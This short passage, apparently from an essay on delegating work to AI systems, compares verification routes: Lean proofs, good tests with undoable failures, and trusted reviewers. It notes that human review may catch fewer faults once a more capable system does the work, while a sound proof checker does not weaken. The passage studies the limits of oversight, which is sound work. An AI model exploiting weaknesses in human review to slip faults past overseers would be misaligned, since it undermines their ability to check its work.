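For mathematics with formal proofs, the two dates nearly coincide, and the share of new results with a Lean version is a useful measure of how much of the field has reached this point. People can already delegate code that has good tests if they can undo a failure. If one hidden fault could do lasting damage, they also need a precise specification or a reviewer they have good reason to trust, and it is much harder to predict when they will have either. When people can carry out a plan only once, they may have no reliable way to check it until after they have made the decision.

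Work that is safe to delegate at one time may also become unsafe to delegate later. If overseers rely on review, their success rate may drop when a stronger system takes over the same work, so they have to measure it again for each new system. They do not have to repeat this measurement if the system supplies a complete proof of the right statement, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof however capable the system that wrote it.
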